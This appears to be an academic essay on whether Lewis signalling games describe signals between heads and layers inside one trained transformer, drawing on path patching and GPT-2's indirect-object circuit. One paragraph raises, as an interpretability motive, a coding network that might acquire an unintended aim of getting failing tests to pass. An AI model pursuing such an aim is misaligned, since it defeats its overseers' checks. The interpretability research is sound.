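# Whether sender-receiver analysis applies to signals between components inside one trained network

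## What signalling games and trained networks are

Philosophers, game theorists and biologists use sender-receiver analysis to explain what a signal means. They derive the meaning from how one party produces the signal, how another uses it, and what keeps the two practices coordinated. The philosopher David Lewis set out the approach in his 1969 book *Convention* to defend the idea that meanings rest on convention. Others have since applied it to bacteria, bee dances, monkey alarm calls and signalling inside a single body.

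A neural network of the kind behind current chatbots also passes intermediate results from part to part. Applying Lewis's model to it means treating one part as a sender, a later part as a receiver, and the numbers passed between them as a signal with a meaning. Lewis built the model for two separate agents, though, and a network is one object that engineers train all at once, so it is not obvious whether the model still applies.

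### The Lewis game

The game has two players. The sender observes the state of the world but can respond only by producing a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and can act in a way that matters to both players. Lewis illustrated this with the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defences accordingly. Godfrey-Smith, in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, calls this a division of labour in which the sender acts as the receiver's eyes and the receiver acts as the sender's hands.

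In the usual notation, states are S1, S2 and so on, with probabilities P(S1), P(S2); signals are M1, M2 (M for "message"); and acts are A1, A2. The sender's rule, f_S, assigns a signal to each state, and the receiver's rule, f_R, assigns an act to each signal. Applying f_S and then f_R gives a mapping F from states to acts. In the basic game, payoffs depend only on the act and the state, so a signal affects them only through the act the receiver chooses. The players have a common interest when, in each state, both prefer the same act.

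Now take two states, each with probability 0.5, two signals and two acts. A1 is the right act in S1 and A2 is the right act in S2. A right act pays each player 1 and a wrong act pays 0. The average payoff is then

P(S1) × payoff(F(S1), S1) + P(S2) × payoff(F(S2), S2).

Each player has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairings:

| Sender's rule | M1→A1, M2→A2 | M1→A2, M2→A1 | always A1 | always A2 |
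|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1→M1, S2→M2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S1→M2, S2→M1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always M1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| always M2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two pairings always produce the right act and have a payoff of 1. Lewis called such a pairing a signalling system. Two others always produce the wrong act and have a payoff of 0. In the remaining twelve, the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, or both, and the average payoff is 0.5, which the receiver would also get by always choosing the same act.

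A signalling system is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own rule. In this game, a player who does so does strictly worse. But a sender who always produces M1 and a receiver who always performs A1 are also in equilibrium. If the sender starts to distinguish the states, the receiver still ignores the signals, and if the receiver starts to attend to the signals, they carry no information about the state because they are always the same. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Nothing favours one of the two signalling systems over the other, so one lantern could have meant "by sea". Lewis called a stable pairing of rules a convention if another pairing could have served as well, though he added some further conditions about what the parties know of each other.

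*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content that a signal such as M1 can have. Its *informational* content is the probabilities of the states once the signal has occurred. Under the sender's rule in the top row of the table, M1 moves the probability of S1 from 0.5 to 1 and that of S2 to 0, so its informational content is (1, 0). That holds whatever the receiver does, even in the reliably wrong pairing, where the payoff is 0. A signal has *functional* content only where some process of selection keeps the system at an equilibrium. This content is the state or states whose match with the receiver's act helps to keep both rules in place, and M1 has none in the reliably wrong pairing. The distinction will matter for networks because correlations between internal numbers and outside facts are fairly easy to find there, and a correlation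 alone establishes only informational content.

### Selection and learning instead of rational choice

Lewis assumed that players were rational and knew a good deal about each other, which are demanding assumptions for animals such as monkeys. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, dropped both in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract* and relied on natural selection instead. In principle, any process will serve if it keeps rules that turn out well and drops rules that turn out badly. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, list four, roughly in order of the mental capacity they require: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. In each, the sender's and receiver's rules partly explain each other. Whether gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks,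 belongs on that list is a separate question.

The standard model of selection is the replicator dynamics. If x is the share of a population that follows some rule, W the average payoff of that rule and W̄ the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x (W − W̄),

so a rule spreads as long as it does better than average. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, reports that with two equally likely states this process carries almost every starting mixture to a signalling system. The result is fragile, however. Suppose S1 occurs 90 per cent of the time. A receiver who always performs A1 now averages 0.9 without any signals. In a population where half the senders always produce M1 and half always produce M2, a newcomer who starts acting on the signals averages only 0.5 and loses out, as Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*,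 works through. With three equally likely states there is a further trap, in which one signal does duty for two states and the players succeed two thirds of the time; simulations ended there in between 4 and 5 per cent of runs. Skyrms had once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty". After these results he wrote, of that claim, "I was wrong."

### Signals and cues

A walker can infer rain from a dark cloud, but clouds do not darken for the walker's benefit. Biologists call such a sign a cue. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, using a cue does not affect the process that produces it.

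*Convention for One* (2026), a short paper on conventions that a single person keeps, gives an example of a signal. Kate has a pill to take well before breakfast, and takes it at night if she happens to be awake. By morning she cannot remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping the bottle over after taking the pill. The tipped bottle is a signal because the earlier Kate tips it for the later Kate to act on. She could also work out whether she had taken the pill from the number left in the bottle, if she remembered yesterday's count, but that number is a cue because it falls whether or not anybody looks at it.

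Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, distinguishes signals, cues and coercion by whether the producer's behaviour evolved to affect the receiver and whether the receiver's response evolved to be affected. A signal meets both conditions, a cue meets only the second, and coercion meets only the first. Cues can also turn into signals. On one well-known account, dogs first bared their teeth because they were about to bite, and other dogs that noticed could get away or threaten back. Selection on both parties then turned the bared teeth into a threat display.

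Godfrey-Smith argues that signs can't accumulate elaborate structure without a sender whose habits respond to how the sign is used. A simple mechanical reader can therefore get only simple things out of a cue, though a clever reader can infer a great deal from any trace. He allows one exception, the genome. A simple mechanism reads DNA, yet the sequences are very complicated, and evolution shaped them without being a sender. This exception may be relevant to networks, because training also produces intricate states without being a sender or receiver.

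The sender and receiver can also belong to one individual, as with Kate's bottle. The philosopher Andrei Marmor had denied that people can have conventions with themselves, arguing that a person is not ignorant of her own past behaviour as she is of other people's. *Convention for One* responds with cases in which memory fails, or in which remembering takes more effort than tipping a bottle. A signal is needed when one party lacks access to facts that the other has, and this can happen within one person. It does not follow that it happens between the layers of a network, where later layers may have direct access to the earlier results.

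### Describing and directing

Some signals describe how things are, and others direct action. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates the difference with a list of items and a bag. If the list directs what goes into the bag and the two disagree, the bag's contents should change. If the list is an inventory of the bag, a disagreement means the list is wrong. The same written list could serve either purpose. Millikan calls the inventory descriptive and the list of things to get directive. The literature on signalling games more often uses *indicative* and *imperative* for much the same distinction.

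A sign can also describe and direct at once. When a cook calls out "Hot pan behind you!", the call reports where the pan is and gets the other cook to stand still. Millikan named such signs pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Her wider theory is a form of teleosemantics, which derives a state's content from the functions of whatever produces and uses it. According to *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, the producer of a descriptive sign has the function of matching the sign to some state of affairs, so that the consumer can do its own task when that state obtains. With a directive sign, the consumer's function is to make the world match the sign. Millikan holds that the most primitive mental representations, in people and other animals, are pushmi-pullyu representations.

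The two-state Lewis game cannot separate indicative from imperative content. In a signalling system, M1 occurs exactly when S1 obtains and exactly when the receiver performs A1, so "S1 obtains" and "do A1" fit M1 equally well. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith, Lewis suggested that the signal is indicative if the receiver has more discretion about how to respond, and imperative if the sender has more discretion. Later authors have tried to turn this into a formal test.

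### Inside a transformer

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose basic job is to predict the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the network looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at the token's position. The network then applies a stack of layers, and each part of each layer takes the stream as input and adds its result to this running sum. Researchers say that a part "reads from" and "writes to" the stream, meaning only that its output depends on the stream and is added to it.

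Each layer contains attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. *Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a "query". It uses two other matrices to get a "key" and a "value" from that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with all the keys, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and blends the values in those shares. It then multiplies the blend by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. In "Mary put down the book because she", a head working at "she" might draw most of its blend from "Mary". *MLP blocks* work on one position at a time. A block multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the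 stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers have since studied in detail, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, and a stream of 768 numbers per position. A head, an MLP block or a whole layer each counts as a component.

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, about 124 million of them in that small GPT-2. After training, they stay the same for every text. *Activations* are the numbers that the components compute from a particular text, so they change with the input. In Lewis's vocabulary, a component's weights fix its rule, and an activation might be a signal.

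Training begins with random weights and a large body of text. At each step the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it did. The usual loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, from the output back to the first layer, how much the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

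new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight).

Training adjusts all the weights in all the components together, over a very large number of such steps. Machine-learning researchers call this end-to-end training. Later stages may replace next-token prediction with human ratings or success at tasks, but they still train the network to raise or lower a single number. No stage scores individual heads or layers separately.

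### Why apply one to the other

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, often find an activation pattern that correlates with something recognisable and then have to work out its role. For example, a network that writes software might have a pattern in its residual stream that appears whenever the program it is working on fails its tests. The pattern might describe the situation ("the tests are failing") as part of the network's model of its world, or it might set an aim ("get the tests to pass") that the network would pursue in different ways as circumstances change. Anyone checking whether a network has acquired an unintended aim needs to tell these apart, but the correlation between the pattern and the failing tests is the same in both cases. Sender-receiver analysis is attractive here because it is meant to determine what a pattern represents from how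 it is produced and used.

There is some precedent for applying sender-receiver analysis within a single system. Millikan's producers and consumers can be inside one head, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith apply the framework within organisms, where hormones fit it rather well and patterns of neural activity less so. They also warn that human beings are "enthusiastic sign-detectors", quick to see messages and readers in arrangements that only partly resemble them. This warning seems relevant to interpreting a network's activations. On their view, being a sender-receiver system is a matter of degree.

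Several features of trained networks make sender-receiver analysis hard to apply to their components. Nearly every component both takes in activations and adds its own, so the roles are unclear, and Godfrey-Smith already finds sender and sign poorly separated in most organisms. Lewis's players each have a payoff, and the two payoffs can differ, but an attention head has only its effect on a single loss that belongs to the whole network. Training adjusts both sender and receiver in the same step and from the same calculation, which is not obviously the mutual adaptation that holds a convention in place. Whatever one component adds to the residual stream is available to every later one, and if several of them use it differently, it is hard to say which use fixes the meaning. Finally, Revere's sexton could see the British troops, but a middle layer of a language model receives only numbers that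 earlier layers computed from a text somebody typed, so a message between two layers might concern nothing beyond the network's own earlier calculations.

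## Which components could be senders and receivers

Machine-learning researchers have used Lewis games for years, but usually with two separate networks as the players. In the standard version, described in *On The Plurality of Graphs* (2020), a sender network gets a target image and chooses symbols from a vocabulary, and a receiver network uses those symbols to pick the target out of a set of candidate images. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) comes closer to a single system by recasting the game as a beta-VAE, a kind of network in which one half compresses an input and the other half rebuilds it from the compressed version. Nobody appears to have modelled the heads or layers of one trained language model as players in a Lewis game, but interpretability researchers already sort the parts of such a model into senders and receivers for other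 purposes, using a method called path patching.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the network scored the correct name above the other in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. They measured the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

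Path patching measures how much one part of the network directly affects another. Wang and colleagues call the first part the "sender", which is always an attention head. The "receiver" can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.

1. Run the network on the original sentence and on a second sentence with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. Record the output of every head in both runs.
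2. Run the original sentence again with every head's output held at its recorded value, except that the sender's output comes from the second sentence.
3. Record what the receiver would take in during this altered run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver that recorded input, and let everything after it compute as usual. See how far the logit difference falls.

Because step 2 freezes all the other heads, the change can reach the receiver only by a route that misses them. A large fall, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, means that the receiver depends directly on that sender for something the task needs. Other researchers took up the method and its vocabulary. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), for example, treats heads 8.5 and 9.2 of GPT-2 small "as receivers" and traces part of what they use back to two heads in layer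 7. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from 0.)

Path patching identifies senders in a weaker sense than Lewis's. It shows that the receiver uses what the sender writes, but not that training shaped the sender's rule because of that use. Receivers use cues too, so a cue would pass this test as easily as a signal.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads that are mostly responsible for it. The main heads form a chain, which is easier to follow from input to output. A head "attends to" a token when it takes a large share of its blend from that token's position.

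At the second "John", two *duplicate-token heads* (0.1 and 3.0) attend to the first "John" and add information about its position to the stream. Two *induction heads* (5.5 and 6.9) supply the same information indirectly. Earlier heads record, at the word after the first "John", that a "John" came just before it, and the induction heads match the second "John" to that word.

At the last word, "to", four *S-inhibition heads* (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and copy the information from there into the residual stream at "to". The S stands for the subject, John.

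Three *name-mover heads* (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also working at "to", then use this information in their queries. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to "Mary", and they raise the score of whichever name they attend to by adding a vector to the stream. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' contribution with their contribution from a sentence about other people, the name movers shifted their attention towards the first "John".

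The S-inhibition heads might be passing on the repeated name, its position, or both. To separate these, Wang and colleagues fed the network S-inhibition outputs taken from altered sentences. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause, for instance, leaves the repeated name as it was but moves its first occurrence. The logit difference started at 3.55. With the position reversed it fell to −0.99, so the network now preferred "John". With the name reversed and the position intact it was 1.77, and with both reversed it was −3.16. A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7 per cent of the starting value:

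logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 for the original information and −1 for the reversed information. The position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

The position signal looks much like the lanterns. There are two states (the repeated name comes first or second), the S-inhibition heads produce a different output in each, and the name mover responds with one of two acts, attending to the second name or to the first. The signal also passes a test from Godfrey-Smith's *Signs and Symbolic Behavior* (2014) for telling signs from other things one party gives another. A sign prompts behaviour whose success depends on something other than the sign. A glass of water I hand you to drink is not a sign, because it is useful in itself. The position of the first "John" is useful to a name mover only because of the word at that position. The name mover's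 own output is closer to the water, since the network only has to convert it into a higher score for "Mary".

The account of the circuit is incomplete. The 26 heads alone reach 87 per cent of the full network's logit difference, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently. The largest gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the full network's logit difference. However, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, with different heads in the same roles.

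### Channels in the weights

Path patching finds a link between two heads by running sentences through the network. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the links in the weights themselves. Two matrices sum up a head. One, the product of its value and output matrices, gives what the head writes. The other, the product of its query and key matrices, gives how strongly it attends from one position to another. If an earlier head writes along directions to which a later head's matrix responds, the product of the two matrices will be large, so they used a score that researchers had proposed in 2021:

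score(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. For whole heads the score was mostly noise. Heads that were known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones.

They then split each matrix with the singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ.

Each term is a part of the head, with its own strength s, that responds to one direction in the residual stream and produces output along one direction. Splitting the heads into these terms made the links between them clear. One of the 64 terms in S-inhibition head 8.6 matched name mover head 9.9 far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average, and the other S-inhibition heads showed a similar pattern.

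To check that the mover depends on these strands, Merullo and colleagues measured its attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John", which they call the inhibition score. Deleting the best-matching strand from a single S-inhibition head lowered the score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it made little difference. Keeping only the best-matching strand in each of the heads lowered the score from about 0.7 to about 0.3, while keeping only the strand with the largest s lowered it to 0.04. The mover therefore does not use the strand that a head writes most strongly, and nobody could have identified the signal by examining the sender alone.

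Next they replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one strand's output direction on 200 sentences, half with "Mary" first and half with "John" first. A negative multiple made the mover avoid the first name and a positive one made it avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. Random heads and strands outside the channel had no such effect. The mover, as receiver, responded to the experimenters' signal as it would have to the same signal from head 8.10.

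Experiments of this kind can mislead, because editing a few directions may change the output by a route that the network does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). Merullo and colleagues repeated a test from that paper, exchanging only the part of the activations along their channel between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference and switched the network's choice of name in 35 per cent of cases. On the same measures, the earlier paper had reported −8 per cent and 0 per cent for a baseline, and 111.5 per cent and 45.1 per cent for a direction optimised for the purpose. A direction read off the weights does nearly as well as the optimised one, which is fairly good evidence that the channel is real.

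The same heads are active in a list task, in which Merullo and colleagues gave the network a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one missing, and the network had to name the missing object. By varying three strands together, they could steer the mover to particular items, though the regions of this three-dimensional space that belonged to each item began to break up at around nine or ten items. Setting the strands to the right region raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, the same as the unaltered network's accuracy with four, so the mover could evidently use better signals than the S-inhibition heads were producing.

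Merullo and colleagues found a similar channel in Pythia-160m, another small language model, where one inhibiting head affects one mover mainly through a single strand. They found no such channel between the induction heads and the heads that feed them, although path patching shows a causal link there too, so a causal link between two heads need not run through a channel of this kind.

More recent work traces such signals without a second sentence for comparison. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found low-dimensional signals between heads of GPT-2 and showed that they affect the model's performance on the indirect-object task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start with one head attending to one token. They split everything that earlier components wrote into small pieces, one for each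 combination of an earlier component and a strand of the head. They remove the pieces that matter most, one after another, until the head's attention to the token drops below a threshold. They treat the removed pieces as the signals and continue upstream from the heads that wrote them. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the traces averaged 85 components and 154 signals, compared with 205 components and 639 signals using the previous version of the method. Most signals used a single direction.

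Franco and colleagues also had a language model write a short description of each signal from the texts in which it was strongest, then judge whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By that standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160m and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. They present the test as a way to tell signal from noise, and passing it is only weak evidence that a signal has meaning. Training does seem to produce such channels. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) compared heads in a Pythia model at the start and end of training, and found that a head's preference for one token over others generally depended on fewer strands by the end.

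### How to divide a network into units

The objections to treating parts of a brain as senders and receivers also apply to components of a trained network. Godfrey-Smith, quoted in the philosopher Marc Artiga's *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, describes a huge network of neurons in the brain, each affecting others. Any neuron's firing could count as a signal, as the reception of one or as the sending of another, "depending on how one divides things up". In *Signaling in the Brain*, Rosa Cao (2014) asks which units should count as senders and receivers. Neurons are the default choice, with their electrical pulses as the signals, but she thinks synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit the sender-receiver picture more cleanly, and some non-neuronal cells might also qualify.

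A component can be a receiver in one exchange and a sender in the next. Skyrms has modelled chains and relays, and an S-inhibition head is a relay, since it takes a position from the duplicate-token heads and passes it on to the name movers. But it would be a problem if only an observer's preference determined where one party ends and the next begins. Artiga considers three versions of this worry and thinks none is fatal.

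The first argument is that any way of dividing a brain into mechanisms would be arbitrary. Artiga replies that neuroanatomy and neurophysiology exist to find the right divisions, and that without further argument we have no reason to think they must fail. A transformer is already divided into heads by design, but the circuit work suggests that a head often isn't a functional unit. One strand in 64 carries most of a head's link to the mover, and the score that Merullo and colleagues used gave sensible results only after they had split the heads up. Franco and colleagues go further and treat the unit as a combination of an earlier component and a single strand of the later head. Strands are rather like Cao's synapses, in that they are smaller than the obvious unit and fit the signalling picture better.

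A single head can also be too small a unit to count as the sender. All four S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream at the same position, and the name mover head's query depends on the sum of their outputs. Because the name mover cannot respond to any one of the four separately, it is as reasonable to treat the group as the sender as it is to treat any one head that way.

The second worry is that, even if the mechanisms exist, it is unclear which is the receiver: A, B, or A and B together. Artiga answers with a dispute about face recognition. Under one hypothesis, the occipital face area passes its results to the fusiform face area, and under another, the order is reversed. Researchers use evidence to argue over the two, so there must be something to find out. In a transformer, the order of the layers rules out one of the two directions, because a head in layer 8 cannot affect one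 in layer 7 on the same pass.

The evidence used in the other half needs more care. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, and critics of the first hypothesis cite them against it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over. Anyone relying on that result alone would wrongly conclude that the name movers are not the receivers in the intact network. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they had not tested this. Artiga's reply still holds, since path patching did identify the name movers, but the method involved freezing the other heads, which cannot be done in a patient.

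Artiga also describes a case in which researchers had defined a receiver too broadly. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognise invented objects called Greebles and found that a brain region supposedly reserved for faces no longer showed a significant preference for faces. Defenders of the face area answered that the measured region included a neighbouring area devoted to bodies. Analysing strands instead of whole heads corrects the same kind of error.

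Treating the MLP blocks as part of the channel still looks like a matter of choice in the circuit work. Path patching freezes the heads between sender and receiver but recomputes the MLP blocks, so whatever those blocks do to the sender's output counts as part of the channel. Wang and colleagues found that the network cannot do the task at all when every MLP block after the first is removed. Someone who started from the MLP blocks could reasonably call some of them senders and receivers, and would get a different list of signals in the same network.

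The last worry is that the theory would count far too many signals. Artiga says this would matter only if it counted many more than cognitive science does, and cognitive science already posits a great many representations. This reply is weaker for networks, because interpretability has no settled inventory to compare with. Franco and colleagues also found that heads in the indirect-object circuit receive systematically different signals when the sentence format changes, and that prompts in different languages share components but often not signals. So a head is a sender or receiver on a range of texts. I think that is tolerable, since the sexton was a sender only on certain nights, but it means that nobody can give a network's heads labels that hold for every text.

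Artiga reports and rejects a stricter view of receivers from Cao's 2012 work, which requires a receiver to be able to affect its own outcomes by acting in the world. No head or layer meets that condition, and only a whole network might. Artiga instead requires each mechanism to have the function of producing or responding to the state, so parts of a system could qualify if training can give them functions.

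### Private knowledge

Revere needed the lantern signal because he couldn't see the harbour. A transformer's later layers can usually read whatever an earlier component read, unless something in between has cancelled it, so it is not obvious why they would need a message from that component.

The name mover fairly clearly depends on the S-inhibition heads for the information that "John" is repeated when it sets its attention to the first "John". That attention depends on a query computed at "to" and a key computed at the first "John". The key can't reflect the repetition, because the stream at any position depends only on the text up to that point, and the second "John" comes later. So the information has to reach the query, which depends only on the stream at "to", and the S-inhibition heads put it there. The name mover could also attend to the second "John" and copy information from it,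 but only after its attention weights are fixed.

Two components working at the same position are weaker candidates for Lewis's roles than a pair in which one head moves information between positions for another. The induction heads in layers 5 and 6 work at the second "John", as the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 do, but they find the first "John" without needing a signal from those heads. An MLP block never has private information with respect to later components at its own position, because it reads only the stream there, which they can also read. As with Kate's pill bottle, saving effort may still be reason enough for a signal, since a later head can do only a limited calculation and may be unable to extract in one step what an MLP block has already worked out. But the head then lacks the information in a looser sense than in Revere's case.

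### Signals that only coordinate

Some signalling needs no private knowledge. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a cox calling the stroke for two rowers. The cox knows nothing about the world that the rowers don't, and it doesn't matter when they row as long as they row together. The call doesn't fit Lewis's model because it coordinates the rowers' acts with each other rather than with a state of the world, as the lanterns do. If one of the rowers calls the stroke instead, he does have private knowledge of when he is about to row. We can then apply Lewis's model by treating his intention as the state, though Godfrey-Smith doubts that this captures the point of the call.

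The position signal tracks a fact about the sentence, much as the lanterns in the Paul Revere example tracked the route of the British. The name movers may be more like a rower who calls his own stroke, so that the others can adjust to what he is doing. Wang and colleagues found that the later backup heads and negative heads depend on the output of the earlier name movers. The negative heads lower the score of the name they attend to. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads copy more and the negative heads push back less, which keeps the total score roughly where it was. The later heads therefore seem to respond to what the earlier heads have done. However, Wang and colleagues don't know how this works, and the later heads could be using the earlier output only as a cue.

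An output that is the same for every text would be a closer match to the cox. Wang and colleagues point out that later parts of a network may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. This offset carries no information about the input, but the later weights work properly only when it is present. The comparison is loose, because a cox calls at a particular moment and the offset is always there. The methods that assign the roles would also miss a constant signal. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence, and Wang and colleagues' knockouts replace it with an average, so both leave a constant output unchanged. Finding a constant signal would mean setting the head's output to zero, which they chose not to do because the results were noisy.

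## Payoffs when every component shares one loss

One possible objection to treating an S-inhibition head as a sender is that a player in a game needs a payoff. The sexton and Paul Revere both wanted Boston defended, but the head doesn't want anything, and training never gives it a score of its own.

Lewis's basic game already gives both players the same payoff, which answers much of this objection. In other games the payoffs are directly opposed, or agree in some states and differ in others. Common interest requires only that sender and receiver prefer the same act in every state. Shared loss is the limiting case, because the payoffs themselves are identical. The S-inhibition head and the name mover have exactly the same loss on every sentence, whatever either of them contributed. The two heads can still divide the work, as the sexton and Revere did.

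Training averages the loss over many texts, so a head's rule can persist even though its output makes some predictions worse. Similarly, monkeys can keep a habit of alarm calling that produces some false alarms.

Something without desires can have payoffs in the sense that evolutionary models use. In classical game theory, payoffs usually stand for what the players want, but in evolutionary models, as Artiga explains, a payoff determines how likely a rule is to survive. It belongs to the rule more than to the individual who follows it, so it makes no difference whether the same individual keeps following the rule or its offspring take it up. To find a neuron's payoffs, we should look for whatever makes its way of responding spread, persist or disappear.

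Artiga reports that in 2012 Cao distinguished three kinds of reward for neurons. The first is local. After an energy-intensive burst of activity, for instance, support cells called astrocytes raise their lactate levels, which feeds the neuron. Coordinated activity on both sides of a synapse also strengthens the connection. The second comes from belonging to a group of neurons that does its task well, which helps all its members survive. The third comes when the whole organism reproduces and its descendants carry neurons of the same type.

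A transformer head receives almost nothing like the first kind of reward. Its situation is closest to the third, because its rule persists as a result of the whole network doing well. Artiga doesn't think it matters that a part's reward depends on many other parts. Storing bile is the gallbladder's function, even though the bile is only useful if the liver and small intestine are also working. He also notes that the three kinds of reward can conflict, since a neuron may gain locally without any benefit to the organism. That conflict can't arise when every component shares a single loss. Many training procedures do penalize large weights, which is a little like making each head use resources for its own upkeep, but they add this penalty to the same loss.

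### Layers and units as players

Several researchers have given precise definitions of components as players, which differ in who the players are, what they choose and what they gain.

*Semantics, Representations and Grammars for Deep Learning* (Balduzzi, 2015) describes the simplest game with a shared loss. It defines a game as a set of players, each of whom chooses some parameters and incurs a loss that may depend on everyone's choices. Balduzzi makes each layer a player that chooses its own weights, and adds a player called Nature that supplies the training examples. He sets every layer's loss equal to the loss of the whole network. If each layer then follows the gradient of its own loss, the result is ordinary backpropagation. The players could also be single units or entire networks, and Balduzzi considers this flexibility an advantage. He calls the essay provisional and says that it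 contains no new theorems, so it shows only that any network trained by gradients can be described as a game.

A very small network shows what common interest looks like in this game. The first layer multiplies its input x by a weight a, the second multiplies the result by a weight b, and the correct output is x itself. If x² averages 1, the squared-error loss is

loss = (1 − ab)².

Both layers share this loss. It is zero when a and b are both 1 and also when both are −1, so the middle value can be x or −x as long as the second layer undoes what the first does. These two solutions are like the two lantern codes. When a and b are both 0, the loss is 1, and neither layer can lower it alone, because the product stays at 0 until both weights change. This is the counterpart of the pooling equilibrium, so sharing a payoff doesn't guarantee that the layers will communicate.

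The example also shows why a game can be easier to analyse than the network. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never higher than the average of its values at those points. The loss above isn't convex in a and b together, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a loss of 0 and the point halfway between them has a loss of 1. But if b is fixed, the loss is convex in a. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (Balduzzi, 2016) starts from this observation. In a linear network, where each unit only adds up weighted inputs, each unit's problem is convex even though the whole network's is not.

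Practical networks also have non-linear functions, which in general destroy convexity. Balduzzi got around this for rectifier units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectifier is in effect a linear unit with a gate. When the gate is closed, the unit contributes nothing to the output and backpropagation doesn't change its weights. Balduzzi therefore defined gated games, in which a player incurs a loss only in the rounds when it is active. He measured each unit by its regret over its active rounds, meaning its total loss minus the total it would have had with the best fixed weights in hindsight. He proved that convolutional networks (a type used mainly for images) with rectifiers converge under backpropagation to a critical point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate that depends on the units' regrets. The proof also covers max-pooling, another common operation.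 A critical point need not be a good solution, and he left the conditions for reaching a local minimum to later work.

In *Deep Learning Games*, Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) proved a closer match between equilibria and the places where training can stop. Their game has three types of player. A "protagonist" at each unit chooses the weights on that unit's incoming connections. A single "antagonist" chooses, for each training example, a linear function that never exceeds the loss. A "zanni" at each unit does the same for the unit's activation function. The protagonists all have the same payoff, which is the negative of the antagonist's. When the antagonist and the zannis have made their best choices, the protagonists' payoff equals minus the training loss.

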